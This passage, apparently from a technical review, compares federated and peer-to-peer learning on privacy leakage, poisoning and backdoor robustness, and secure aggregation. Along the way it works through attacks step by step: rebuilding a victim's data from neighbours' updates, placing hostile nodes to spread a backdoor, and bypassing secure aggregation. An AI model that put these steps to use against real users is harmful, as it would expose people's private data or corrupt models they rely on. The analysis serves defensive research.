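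An active attacker with enough links can also choose the victim's parameters. Suppose the victim's and the third phone's latest values are 0.60 and 0.90, and the attacker wants the average to be 2.00. The attacker sends 3 × 2.00 − 0.60 − 0.90 = 4.50. The attacker can therefore plant an altered model, as a malicious server could, and then rebuild data from the victim's next update. Pasquini and colleagues did this with batches of 64 images. The exact calculation requires the attacker to send its update last, but an attacker who used the previous round's values still controlled at least 98.7% of the victim's model.

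One analysis concludes that any user with enough links to other users can become as powerful as a federated server. Peer-to-peer learning may have many parties with this power, while federated learning has at most one.

In a ring of more than three phones, nobody has a link to all of a neighbour's neighbours, so an attacker can recover exact gradients only in the first round or once the models agree. But in many peer-to-peer systems users choose their own links, and in a wireless network that links nearby devices, an attacker might become someone's neighbour by standing close to them. Pasquini and colleagues point out that a safe topology is hard to enforce without a central coordinator, who could arrange the links to suit an attack. Users could instead accept links only from people they trust, if they can tell who is trustworthy.

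### Reaching people beyond the neighbours

Decentralised training may expose a user's data even when their neighbours in the network are trustworthy. El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet (2024) showed in *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* that a curious user can sometimes reconstruct the data of someone many links away. Updates mix with others as they pass through the network, but an attacker who knows the mixing weights can treat each message as an equation and solve for the individual contributions.

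The simplest case is gossip averaging, in which people repeatedly average numbers without any training. Suppose that three people in a line have the numbers 3, 6 and 12, and the first is the attacker:

1. The middle person sends the attacker 6.
2. The middle person averages all three numbers with equal weights and sends the result, 7.
3. The attacker solves (3 + 6 + x) / 3 = 7 and gets x = 12.

The attacker now has the third person's number without ever having received a message from them. For larger networks, El Mrini and colleagues write the equations as

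$$K_T X = Y_T$$

where $X$ is the list of private numbers, $Y_T$ is everything the attacker has received or already knew after $T$ rounds, and $K_T$ contains the weights. Because $K_T$ depends only on the topology and its weights, a designer can work out in advance whose numbers each participant could recover. This is difficult to judge by eye. In small examples, one additional user could expose everyone or protect many of the others. The number of links an attacker had was a good predictor of success, with a rank correlation of 0.94 in both simulated networks and a network of Facebook friends.

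Training is harder to attack because gradients change in every round and each change adds an unknown. El Mrini and colleagues assume that a phone's gradient stays roughly constant over several rounds, estimate it by least squares, and apply gradient inversion. They tested the attack on a line of 31 phones with the attacker at one end. With a simple model trained on CIFAR-10, they rebuilt informative images from up to 28 links away. With a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, the attack worked from up to 26 links away.

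The conditions favoured the attacker. Each phone had a single record, the attacker knew the topology and the weights, and the attack started when the model was close to its final state. The learning rate also had to be very small ($10^{-6}$ for the handwritten digits), because larger steps change the gradients too much between rounds. A phone keyboard that trains on many different messages would be much harder to attack. The experiments still refute the general claim that distance in the topology keeps data private.

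Hiding individual updates from neighbours is one possible remedy, though *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (2026) presents reconstruction attacks on secure aggregation in peer-to-peer learning.

### A protocol that hides the gradients

Yu and colleagues studied a different kind of peer-to-peer learning. In D-PSGD, a phone trains first and averages afterwards. In their protocol, based on a method called distributed optimisation, a phone does both at once by looking for parameters that fit its own data and also agree with its neighbours' parameters:

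$$w_i^t = \arg\min_w \Bigl( f_i(w) + \sum_j B_{ij}\,(z_{ij}^t)^\top w + \frac{\rho d_i}{2}\|w\|^2 \Bigr)$$

Here $f_i$ is the loss on phone $i$'s data, $d_i$ is its number of neighbours and $\rho$ is a constant. The values $z_{ij}$ push the models on either side of a link towards agreement, and $B_{ij}$ is +1 on one side and −1 on the other. Phones exchange only the changes in the $z$ values.

At the start, neighbours send each other random $z$ values over encrypted connections. Part of this randomness persists throughout training without affecting the final model, so it can act as a mask. This works only if the network has at least as many links as phones. A star of phones around a server has too few, so federated learning can't use this method.

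Yu and colleagues assume a powerful but passive attacker, who controls some of the phones and also intercepts every message on every link. Apart from the starting values, none of the messages is encrypted. In federated learning, this attacker sees every phone's gradient in every round. In the peer-to-peer protocol, the attacker gets the model parameters and can calculate three things about an honest phone's gradient:

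- the gradient plus a mask that stays the same from round to round;
- the change in the gradient between rounds, because subtraction removes the mask;
- the sum of the gradients of all honest phones in the same group, meaning those that can reach one another through honest phones alone.

Suppose one entry of the gradient is 0.6 in one round and 0.5 in the next, and the mask is 40 in both. The attacker calculates 40.6 and 40.5, and learns that the entry fell by 0.1 but not its value in either round.

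The main theorem measures leakage as mutual information, as in the analysis of over-the-air aggregation. If $X_i$ is phone $i$'s private data and $O$ is everything the attacker observes, then

$$I(X_i; O_{\text{peer-to-peer}}) \le I(X_i; O_{\text{federated}})$$

For the same parameters and gradients, the peer-to-peer attacker sees what the federated attacker sees, but with random numbers mixed in. This random mask is unrelated to the private data, so it can't reveal anything more about that data. With no mask, both settings leak the same amount. As the mask grows, peer-to-peer leakage falls towards what the changes and the group's sum reveal.

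In experiments with 50 phones, each holding two images of handwritten digits, an attacker could rebuild the images more accurately in federated learning than in peer-to-peer learning throughout training. In peer-to-peer learning, the rebuilt images got worse in later rounds because the gradients had almost stopped changing. The attacker also had to try every possible label, since the change in a gradient does not reveal it. A small mask made attacks on the masked gradients less effective than attacks on the gradient changes or the sum of the gradients, without reducing the model's accuracy.

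Federated learning also generally leaked more in tests with other image datasets, larger networks and different versions of gradient inversion. The ranking was the same for membership inference attacks.

### Where the proven advantage disappears

The theorem allows the leakage to be equal, as Yu and colleagues found for logistic regression, a simple one-layer model. In the earlier example of a record (3, 5), if the error falls from 0.2 to 0.15, the weight gradient changes by (−0.15, −0.25) and the bias gradient by −0.05. Dividing the first change by the second recovers the full record, (3, 5), despite the mask.

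The advantage also shrinks as the attacker controls more phones, and it vanishes when only one honest phone remains, because the group's sum is then that phone's own gradient. For the same reason, a phone gets no benefit if the attacker controls all its neighbours (only two in a ring), however many honest phones there are elsewhere.

A larger limitation is that the theorem compares decentralised training with unencrypted federated learning. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that encryption can stop eavesdroppers, but consider encrypting every message in a long training process too resource-intensive. That may be true of some small sensors, but phone apps routinely encrypt their traffic. When links are encrypted, eavesdroppers and other users can't read individual gradients, so the theorem's account of federated learning applies only to a curious server. The theorem does not show that a curious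 neighbour learns less than a curious federated user would over encrypted links.

In *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning*, a survey with authors from both of the 2024 teams, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that the training protocol matters more than the topology. They also find that most peer-to-peer methods train first and average afterwards, and that few researchers have explored joint optimisation. The proven advantage therefore does not apply to most peer-to-peer systems in the literature.

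### The same averaging protocol, a different comparison

The protocol can't explain the whole dispute, because Ji and colleagues favoured peer-to-peer learning even with ordinary averaging. They treated the users' gradients as independent random quantities and calculated how much a curious user learns about the others on average. Without added protection, this user sees the neighbours' gradients in full and, in their calculation, nothing from anyone else. In a network of $n$ users and $m$ links, the average leakage is therefore this fraction of what a federated server would learn:

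$$\frac{I_{\text{peer-to-peer}}}{I_{\text{federated}}} = \frac{2m}{n(n-1)}$$

A torus of 36 users has 72 links, so the fraction is about 11%. If every user is linked to every other, it is 100%. The formula leaves out what the attacker could deduce about distant users from later messages, and El Mrini and colleagues' attack relies on such deductions.

Ji and colleagues then tried gradient inversion on ten users who were training ResNet18, another image-recognition network. The attacker was linked to four of the other nine users. On average, images rebuilt from peer-to-peer learning were less accurate than those rebuilt from individual gradients in federated learning, but the difference disappeared when all the users were linked to each other.

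Pasquini and colleagues have been criticised for assuming an honest federated server, since people often propose peer-to-peer learning because they don't trust the server. The objection is fair for their comparison between users, but they also compared a peer-to-peer neighbour with a curious server.

Ji and colleagues' other objection is that the 2023 results rely on one type of membership inference. They ran two tests of their own, scored so that 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect:

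| Membership inference test | Federated learning | Peer-to-peer learning |
|---|---|---|
| Compares gradients | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Uses the model's loss | 0.52 | 0.57 |

Federated learning looks much worse than peer-to-peer learning on the gradient test and slightly better on the test that uses the model's predictions. This is a good reason to be cautious about the 2023 measurements, which came from the prediction test, and not to conclude from the gradient test alone that peer-to-peer learning is safer.

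### Another user or the server?

Most of these results are compatible once the two attackers in each comparison are clear:

| Work | Attacker in peer-to-peer learning | Attacker in federated learning | Which leaks more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | A neighbour | A user who sees only the combined model | Peer-to-peer |
| Pasquini and colleagues | A neighbour with enough links | The server | About equal |
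| Yu and colleagues | Some of the users, who also intercept every link | Someone who sees every gradient | Federated, or equal |
| Ji and colleagues | An average user | Someone who sees every gradient | Federated, or equal |
| Ji and colleagues | An average user | Someone who sees only the average | Peer-to-peer |

The last row comes from Ji and colleagues' own proof, for what they describe as the ideal case of a trustworthy server. It gives the same ranking as Pasquini and colleagues' comparison between users. Both results imply that someone who trusts the server but not the other users should prefer federated learning.

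For someone who distrusts the server, the answer also depends on the number of possible attackers. In the torus, one curious user sees the updates of only four of the other 35 people, whereas a curious server sees everyone's. But each person now has four neighbours who might be curious. If any given party has an independent 1% chance of being curious, the chance that a curious party reads a particular person's updates is 1% in federated learning and

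$$1 - 0.99^4 \approx 3.9\%$$

in the torus. Removing the server would reduce this person's risk only if the server's chance of being curious were above 3.9%. That might be true of an unknown company's server and a group of hospitals that know one another, but it is less likely for a well-run server and a crowd of strangers. The calculation treats every neighbour's view as equally revealing as the server's, which overstates the risk from neighbours who can't recover the exact gradient. It also ignores attacks from further away.

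### Which links leak less?

In peer-to-peer learning, how devices are connected still affects privacy. In *Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks*, Touat, Nicolas and colleagues (2024) simulated up to 150 devices with 2 to 25 neighbours each. They attacked every device's model and used the victim's own data to tune the test, so the results represent an unusually well-informed attacker. The study doesn't include a comparison with federated learning, so it can't settle whether removing the server improves privacy, but it does show what makes peer-to-peer models more or less revealing.

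The models leaked less when updates mixed faster. When each device had two fixed neighbours, an attack identified up to 91.8% of training records, depending on the dataset, while wrongly flagging no more than 1% of other records. When devices kept changing neighbours, the highest figure was 20.3%, and the models were also more accurate. Ten changing neighbours worked almost as well as 25 fixed ones and needed only 40% as many messages. Leakage also fell when devices merged several incoming models at once instead of merging each one as it arrived.

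El Mrini and colleagues warn that changing neighbours can increase the privacy risk, because a curious user then has direct contact with more people. Touat and colleagues' experiments do not count this extra contact, because they measure how much each model reveals to someone who can see all the models. Additional links make each model less revealing but show it to more people, which explains why they look harmful in Ji and colleagues' results and helpful in Touat and colleagues'.

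Real users also differ from one another more than the devices in most of these tests. When Touat and colleagues gave devices very different mixes of customer purchase data, the models' best accuracy fell from 77.4% to 52.4%, and membership inference became more successful throughout training. Changing neighbours helped but did not make up for the differences in data. Models that overfitted early remained vulnerable even after they had improved on new data, so a designer can't rely on later rounds of mixing to undo an early leak.

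## Does spreading training across devices make it harder to disrupt or take over?

Writers also recommend peer-to-peer learning for its reliability. *Connectivity-Aware Client Selection in Decentralized Federated Learning* lists hardware failures, network outages and malicious attacks as server problems that can halt federated learning and compromise the shared model. Without a server, no single machine's failure stops training for everyone. But more machines then influence what the model learns, and attackers may control some of them.

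### When the server fails

*Failure-tolerant Distributed Learning for Anomaly Detection in Wireless Networks* (Katzef, Cullen and colleagues, 2023) studies devices that monitor a network for unusual activity, such as Bluetooth signals where there used to be only wi-fi. The devices train an autoencoder, a model that compresses a sample of radio activity and then rebuilds it. The model learns to rebuild normal activity well, so a large error suggests an anomaly.

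Their training method is a hybrid of federated and peer-to-peer learning:

1. The devices form clusters, and one device in each cluster acts as its head.
2. Each head combines its members' gradients, as a federated server would.
3. The heads pass a running average along a chain, weighting each cluster by its number of samples.
4. The last head adjusts the model and sends it to every device.

If an ordinary device fails, training loses that device's data. If a head fails, its whole cluster drops out and the other clusters carry on. Katzef and colleagues removed one machine halfway through training on simulated wi-fi data and repeated each experiment ten times. The score is the chance that the finished model rates a random anomaly as more unusual than a random normal sample, so 0.5 means guessing:

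| What fails | Hybrid | Federated learning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One ordinary device | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| The server, or one cluster head | 0.75 | 0.64 |

The gap after a server failure was wider on pictures of clothing, at 0.85 against 0.65. The hybrid was not always the best method. FeSEM, which trains several models in parallel, scored 0.80 on the wireless data after a server failure when all its models were counted, though its best single model scored only 0.71.

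A hybrid also has more heads that can fail. Katzef and colleagues suggest comparing designs by their expected score, $\sum_s p_s J_s$, where $p_s$ is the probability of scenario $s$ and $J_s$ is the score in it. Suppose a federated server has a 5% chance of failing during training, and so does each of a hybrid's five cluster heads. Federated learning's expected score is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.64 ≈ 0.79. The hybrid has a 23% chance of losing at least one head, and if losing several lowers the score only as much as losing one, its expected score is also about 0.79. The hybrid avoids the worst outcome, but its average score is no better unless its heads are more reliable than the server.

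The experiment gave federated learning no replacement server, but *Flotilla* (2025) describes a test that did. The researchers killed the server after every five rounds, then resumed training from its saved state, either on the same machine or on a second one. Accuracy followed much the same path as in a run without failures, and resuming took under a second, compared with about 178 seconds for a round of training. In *DIST-FL* (2026), nine servers shared aggregation. Crashes of ordinary servers had almost no effect, and losing the lead server caused a short delay. Training stopped only when more servers crashed than the design could tolerate.

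A federated system can survive a server failure without becoming peer-to-peer by switching to a standby aggregation server. The standby server needs no raw data, so unlike a backup of a central data store, it does not create another copy of users' messages.

Peer-to-peer learning needs its own precautions. If phones form a line, losing one in the middle splits the network in two. A ring stays connected after one loss, but losing two phones that are not neighbours can split it. When every phone waits for its neighbours before averaging, one crashed phone can also hold up the rest. *Fault-Tolerant Decentralized Distributed Asynchronous Federated Learning with Adaptive Termination Detection* (Akkinepally, Piduguralla and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets devices proceed without waiting, but the researchers still had to add ways to handle crashed devices and lost messages.

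How much an interruption matters depends on the application. If training stops for a day, a phone keyboard keeps making suggestions with its existing model, but a network still training its first anomaly detector has no earlier model to use.

### One false update

In decentralised training, a hostile device can send any numbers as its model update, and the aggregator cannot check them against the data. A malicious user can also upload false examples in central training, but the operator can inspect them.

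Suppose four honest phones send changes of 0.10, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.15 for one parameter. Their mean is 0.125. If a fifth phone sends 10.00, the mean rises to 2.10. An attacker who controls the fifth phone and knows or can estimate the other values can choose the mean $m$ by sending $5m - 0.50$. In federated averaging, the attacker may also be able to increase the phone's weight in the mean by overstating how many examples it holds.

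Two simple rules resist the extreme value:

- The median takes the middle value, here 0.13.
- A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, here (0.12 + 0.13 + 0.15) / 3 ≈ 0.133.

The aggregator applies the median or the trimmed mean to each parameter separately. Both rules fail if enough phones are hostile. If a second phone turns hostile and the values are 0.10, 0.12, 0.13, 10.00 and 10.00, the median is still 0.13, but trimming one value from each end leaves a 10.00 in the average, which rises to 3.42. With three hostile phones out of five, the median fails too.

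In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026), two of the six participants were coordinated attackers, and the model's error was 84.0 with a trimmed mean and 37.3 with a median. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), one attacker among 11 honest participants sent random noise. Plain averaging broke down completely, while the trimmed mean and the median both resisted the attack. However, the model trained with the median reached an accuracy of only about 60%, so a robust rule can lower accuracy even when it works.

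These rules also need the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. The method in *Fast, Private, and Protected* does not sort or evaluate individual updates. It recovers after an attack and uses reputation scores to favour reliable participants in later rounds.

### Honest devices that look hostile

In the example, the false value stood out because the honest phones sent nearly the same value. But among real users, a nurse and a football fan type different words, and their phones may push the same parameter in opposite directions.

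Suppose the four honest changes are −0.60, −0.10, 0.30 and 0.90. Their mean is again 0.125. The hostile phone now sends 0.80, which is less extreme than one of the honest values. The plain mean becomes 0.26, the median 0.30 and the trimmed mean 0.33. Both defences are further from the honest average than the plain mean is, because they give less weight to honest but unusual values. *GuardFed* (2025) also describes how natural differences between updates mask small hostile changes.

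The effect also appears in a large benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, which covers 15 attacks and 17 defences. The figures below are average accuracies under eight attacks that falsify updates, for a model that reads handwritten digits and takes one training step per round:

| Rule for combining updates | Devices with similar data | Devices with unlike data |
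|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 71.2% | 47.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6% | 39.8% |
| Median | 91.9% | 52.3% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% |

When data differed between devices, the trimmed mean did worse than no defence. The defences still averaged 93.7% accuracy on such data without an attack, so the differences alone do not explain the low scores.

FLTrust did best, but it relies on a trusted central server, which computes its own update from a small, clean dataset. The server ignores updates that point in the opposite direction, gives more weight to those closer to its own in direction, and scales them all to the same size. A peer-to-peer network has no such server, and a single phone's data would be a poor reference for judging updates from users who type about other things.

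In a separate test with 50 devices, Zhang, Liu and colleagues raised the number of hostile ones from five (10%) to 24 (48%). Accuracy fell by about 35% with Krum, a rule that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, but by about 1% with FLTrust.

Sharma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had written in *How to Learn Collaboratively* that the integrity of federated learning was "currently considered a solved problem", though they expected that new attacks might require stronger defences. The benchmark results do not support that view, at least when data differ between devices.

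### Hidden triggers and realistic attackers

An attacker may prefer a model that seems to work but has a backdoor, which makes it misbehave only on a chosen trigger. In a keyboard's model, the trigger could be the name of a bank. Overall accuracy hardly changes, so the operator may not notice.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* that many experiments assume that attackers control too many devices. Some make 20% to 50% of devices hostile, or let the same attackers take part in every round, but a server usually picks devices at random. If it picks ten out of 100 each round, an attacker must control about 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of holding at least four of the ten places.

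Chen and colleagues therefore tested six backdoor attacks with only 1% to 10% of the devices hostile, random device selection, and differences in the devices' data, speed and connections. The server used plain averaging. Several attacks that had looked reliable under ideal conditions became erratic. On one set of shopping records, an attack succeeded at a high rate but also ruined the model's ordinary accuracy, which would have exposed it. Some attacks still worked well on several image and text datasets.

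A small group of attackers still gets regular chances to interfere. With five hostile devices among 100, at least one is among the ten chosen in about 42% of rounds. The attackers may not need to know what honest devices send. *XFED* (2026) describes an earlier attack, PoisonedFL, that works from the shared model alone by keeping its false updates consistent from round to round.

Few federated learning systems seem ready for poisoning attacks. Chen and colleagues reviewed 14 platforms and simulators from companies and universities, and found that only three offered a defence.

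### Choosing which peers to attack

In federated learning, a false update that the server accepts reaches everyone in the next version of the model, whichever phone sent it. In peer-to-peer learning, a false update passes from neighbour to neighbour and weakens as it spreads. This slower spread can contain an attack, but it also makes some devices much more valuable to an attacker than others.

Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, measure the influence of a set of hostile devices $B$ on the honest devices $H$ over $T$ rounds as

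$$\Phi_T = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i \in H}\sum_{k \in B}(W^t)_{ik}$$

Here $(W^t)_{ik}$ is the weight of device $k$'s update at device $i$ after $t$ rounds of averaging. The attacker adds devices to the set one at a time, always choosing the one that raises $\Phi_T$ most, and can then try swapping devices to raise it further. The attacker needs a map of the network but no access to anyone's data.

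In one simulation, 50 devices, five of them hostile, learned to read handwritten digits by plain averaging for 30 rounds. The hostile devices planted a backdoor that made the model read any digit as a zero if the image had a small white square in the corner. In a network with a few highly connected hubs, the backdoor worked on 19.7% of test images when the hostile devices were in random positions and on 59.5% when the attacker chose their positions. A cruder attack, meant only to spoil the model, lowered accuracy by 14.1 percentage points with random positions and 20.5 with chosen ones.

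The choice also mattered in a network that links devices within a certain distance of one another, as short-range radio would. The backdoor's success rate rose from 32.3% to 49.5% in that network. But the attacker knew every link, and the links never changed. A network of moving phones would be harder to map.

Robust averaging is also harder among peers, because each peer compares updates from only a few devices, while a federated server compares updates from many. Sharma and colleagues point out that hostile devices can gather around one victim, so a limit on their number that is safe for the whole network may not be safe for each neighbourhood. For example, a phone that takes the median of its own value and four neighbours' values can tolerate two hostile neighbours but not three. Three attackers are only 0.3% of a network of 1,000 devices, but they can take over that phone's model if all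 three are its neighbours. With plain averaging, one active neighbour has similar control.

*Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* reports a test on a research cloud with ten participants, some of which sent random noise and lied about their links. The honest participants' models did no better than guessing with plain averaging, but reached high accuracy with a protocol that tracked which peers were trustworthy.

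### The central points that remain

Even without a central server, the devices still share some parts, and an attacker may find it easier to take over one of these than to compromise phones one by one.

Control of the app and its update channel would give an attacker the most power. Every phone runs training code from the same developer, so anyone who can publish a signed update can replace that code everywhere. The new version could stop training, send false model updates from every phone, or switch off robust averaging. The other defences would not help, because they are part of the app. A tampered extension reached users through this kind of channel in October 2026, when Cursor's marketplace served it for 11 hours.

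An identity or key service controls which devices may join. If attackers take it over, they can exclude honest phones until training stops, or admit thousands of fake ones (a Sybil attack). A median over 1,000 honest phones fails once the attacker adds more than 1,000 fakes. In a peer-to-peer network, a compromised key service could also give two neighbours false keys, so that an attacker between them could replace their updates.

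The coordinator chooses the model, the training settings and usually the participants. A hostile coordinator could pick compromised phones in every round, which would defeat the random selection that limits attackers in Chen and colleagues' tests. It could also set a learning rate so high that the model never settles. Peer-to-peer systems may need a coordinator only at the start, in which case breaking into it later would do less harm.

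Many phones also share an operating system, whose maker can change the software on every phone that accepts its updates. A single flaw in that system can let an attacker into many phones at once, so their failures are not independent. Robust averaging assumes that most devices are honest, and an attacker who exploits a widespread flaw can quickly make that assumption false.

The mobile operator carries the messages, so it can block or delay them. Someone who controls its network could block updates from one town's phones, so that the model learns mostly from phones elsewhere. If the app encrypts and authenticates updates from end to end, the operator cannot alter them unnoticed. But if the operator's base station is also the aggregator, whoever controls the station controls the shared model. Phones that exchange updates directly by radio can keep training without the operator, but only with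 peers in range.

An attacker needs only one of these parts, so the European regulators' warning about the weakest link also applies to peer-to-peer learning.

### What a blockchain adds

Some designs replace the coordinator with a blockchain, a record that many machines keep jointly. Each block of entries includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the block before it. If someone changes an old entry, the fingerprints no longer match, so other machines can detect the change and reject it. Afaq and colleagues propose using such a record to exchange model updates between edge devices.

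The record can show which device sent an update and when, and that nobody has altered the update since. It also gives every participant the same version, which prevents a hostile device from sending different updates to different peers. Devices can reach this kind of agreement without a blockchain. *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (2026) tests another agreement protocol with 4 to 13 devices, up to about a third of them hostile, including some that send conflicting updates.

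But a blockchain cannot verify that an update was honest when it arrived. A phone with a valid key can train on false examples and submit the result, and the blockchain will preserve it intact. In 2022, Afaq and colleagues knew of no work that used a blockchain to detect poisoned updates. They listed detection as a research goal but reported no experiments.

Fake participants are a problem here too, since agreement depends on limiting an attacker's share of the vote. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) adds an identity check before anyone can take part. This helps against Sybil attacks, but someone has to issue or vouch for the identities, and an attacker who corrupts that process can still register fake hospitals and fill the record with entries that pass as valid.

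## Which added protections give a provable guarantee, and of what?

Keeping raw data on the device doesn't limit what an update reveals, but some added protections provably do. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from whoever adds them up. Differential privacy limits how much the result can reveal about one person. A system can have either without the other, and both proofs depend on assumptions about the attacker.

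### Masks that cancel

According to *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026), the term "secure aggregation" comes from wireless sensor networks, where a collector needed the total of many readings but not the readings themselves. Federated learning is similar, because the server uses only the sum or average of the updates.

Suppose three devices hold the numbers 4, 7 and 1. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, called a mask: 5 for the first and second devices, 2 for the first and third, and 3 for the second and third. One device in each pair adds the mask and the other subtracts it.

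| Device | Its number | Masks | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | +5, +2 | 11 |
| Second | 7 | −5, +3 | 5 |
| Third | 1 | −2, −3 | −4 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The server adds 11, 5 and −4 and gets 12, the true total. Masks as small as these would still give the server some clues, so a real protocol draws them at random from a large range and wraps the results round like a clock. On a clock with 100 positions, −4 becomes 96, and all 100 positions are equally likely whatever number the device holds. If device $u$ holds $x_u$ and shares the mask $s_{u,v}$ with device $v$, it sends

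$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v > u} s_{u,v} - \sum_{v < u} s_{v,u} \pmod R$$

where $R$ is the number of positions on the clock.

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a protocol for phones. An update may have millions of entries, each needing its own mask. To avoid sending each other long lists of masks, two phones agree on a short secret seed and expand it into the same list of random-looking numbers.

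Phones also lose their connection. If the third device disappears before it sends anything, the server gets 11 + 5 = 16 instead of 11, because nothing cancels the masks 2 and 3. Every device therefore splits its secret key into shares at the start and gives one to each of the others. Any $t$ shares can rebuild the key, but fewer reveal nothing about it. The remaining devices send the server their shares of the missing device's key, and the server rebuilds the key, recalculates the leftover masks and subtracts them.

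This is unsafe if the third device was only slow, because when its −4 arrives late, the server can remove the masks from that too and read the 1. A dishonest server could get the same result by lying about who had dropped out. Each device therefore adds a second, private mask and splits that mask's seed into shares as well. For any one device, the others reveal shares of either its key or its private seed, but never both. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) uses the same rule to protect models trained on patients' brain recordings.

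### What the proof covers

Bonawitz and colleagues proved that a curious server, even with help from fewer than $t$ curious devices, learns nothing about the other devices' updates except their sum. The proof shows that someone who knew only this sum and the colluders' own data could convincingly simulate everything the colluders see. It assumes that attackers can't solve the mathematical problem that protects the key exchange. Without the server's help, curious devices learn nothing about the other devices' updates, including their sum.

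Protecting against an active server requires stronger precautions, because the server could invent all the other devices and receive a "sum" containing only one real update. The devices need a trusted directory of one another's keys and an extra round in which they confirm which devices have dropped out. With 300 phones and $t = 201$, the guarantee then holds even if the server colludes with 99 of them. Any sum the server learns includes updates from at least 102 honest phones, and the protocol still works if 99 phones drop out.

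No version can protect a device if all the others collude with the server. If the first two devices in the example reveal their 4 and 7, the server subtracts them from 12 and gets 1. *One-Shot Secure Aggregation* (2025), a protocol for small connected devices, therefore requires at least two honest devices. *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation With Heterogeneous Client Quantization* (2026) also sets limits on the number of colluding devices and dropouts, but lets devices round their updates to different levels of precision.

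The proof guarantees secrecy, not the accuracy of the total. A hostile device can send double its true values, and the masks make such behaviour harder for the server to detect, as *CQSA* (2026) notes. In 2017, proving that one device's values were in the permitted range would have taken more resources than the entire protocol.

The added traffic is moderate. With 1,024 phones and about a million 16-bit values per update, each phone transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. With 16,384 phones, the factor is 3.62 for updates of the same length and 1.98 for updates 16 times as long. Dropouts greatly increase the server's computing time. In a test with 500 clients and 100,000 values each, it needed 2 seconds when everyone stayed and 143 seconds when 30% dropped out. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* describes a later protocol in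 which each device's computing and data transfer grow much more slowly than the number of devices.

### What the sum still reveals

If a phone's update shows that its owner typed "clinic", secure aggregation hides which phone sent the update. The server may still learn that someone in the group typed the word. A group of 500 strangers protects the owner better than a group of five colleagues. Some sums reveal every individual number. If each number in the example counted visits to the clinic and the total were 0, the server would know that nobody had gone.

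A server also sees many sums during training. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) describes how a curious server can combine sums from different rounds to infer properties of one device's data. If a device took part in some rounds but not others, the differences between the sums contain information about it. Updates change from round to round, so the server can't isolate the device's update just by subtracting one sum from another. The attack identified training records more accurately when it separated out a few features of the updates than when it tried to recover them in full.

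*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that an active server can bypass secure aggregation in a single round by sending different models to different devices. The server gives the target a working model and every other device a version that makes its gradients zero, so the sum is the target's update, however many devices take part. The attack works even against a perfect secure aggregation protocol, because the protocol correctly adds up whatever the devices send. A device could refuse to take part unless it had confirmed that everyone received the same model, but the 2017 proof doesn't require this check.

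The finished model can also leak personal data. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) uses secure aggregation to combine medical data from several institutions, but notes that this doesn't limit what the published result reveals about a donor. The study therefore tests the result with membership inference.

### Overlapping sums between peers

Peer-to-peer learning has no server to add up everyone's updates, so each device adds up its neighbours' updates. *Privacy-Preserving, Dropout-Resilient Aggregation in Decentralized Learning* (2024) adapts the pairwise masks to this setting. Each neighbourhood then produces its own sum, and combining two of these sums can reveal individual updates that each sum hides on its own.

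Suppose a fourth device is a neighbour of all three devices in the example, and a fifth is a neighbour of only the first two. The fourth learns the sum 12 and the fifth learns 11. If their owners share these sums, they can subtract 11 from 12 to get the third device's number, 1, even though both runs of the protocol worked correctly. A single device can also work out one neighbour's update by subtraction if all its other neighbours share their updates with it.

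To do this subtraction, the attackers must know which devices contributed to each sum and with what weight. Some protocols hide the weights, and some hide the neighbours' identities too. *When Topology Betrays Privacy*, which Yu, Ji and two co-authors presented at the ACM CCS security conference in November 2026, describes an attack that can work without this knowledge. It treats the attack as a version of the hidden subset sum problem, in which someone sees several totals and must work out both the numbers and which of them went into each total. Yu and Ji were the lead authors of the two 2024 papers which argued that peer-to-peer learning generally leaks less than federated learning.

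A small case shows the idea. Four colluding devices receive the sums 11, 8, 5 and 12 from the three honest devices, but don't know who contributed to which:

1. The attackers notice that 11 + 8 + 5 = 2 × 12. For one parameter this might be a coincidence, but the same relation holds for every parameter in the update, because it depends only on who is in which sum.
2. Each honest device is either in a sum (1) or not (0), so it has a pattern of four ones and zeros. The pattern must satisfy the same relation, which means that its first three entries add up to twice the fourth.
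3. Apart from all zeros, only three patterns do: 1011, 1101 and 0111. Each belongs to a device that is in the fourth sum and in exactly two of the others.
4. Each device's number is therefore the fourth sum minus the sum that leaves the device out. The attackers calculate 12 − 8 = 4, 12 − 5 = 7 and 12 − 11 = 1.

They now have all three numbers but don't know which device each one came from. In matrix form, the attackers know $Y$ in

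$$Y = W X$$

and look for both the weights $W$ and the updates $X$. To find relations like the one in step 1, they use lattice reduction, a method from code-breaking that searches for short combinations of whole numbers. Peer-to-peer systems often use unequal weights instead of ones and zeros, so the attack first scales the weights up to whole numbers.

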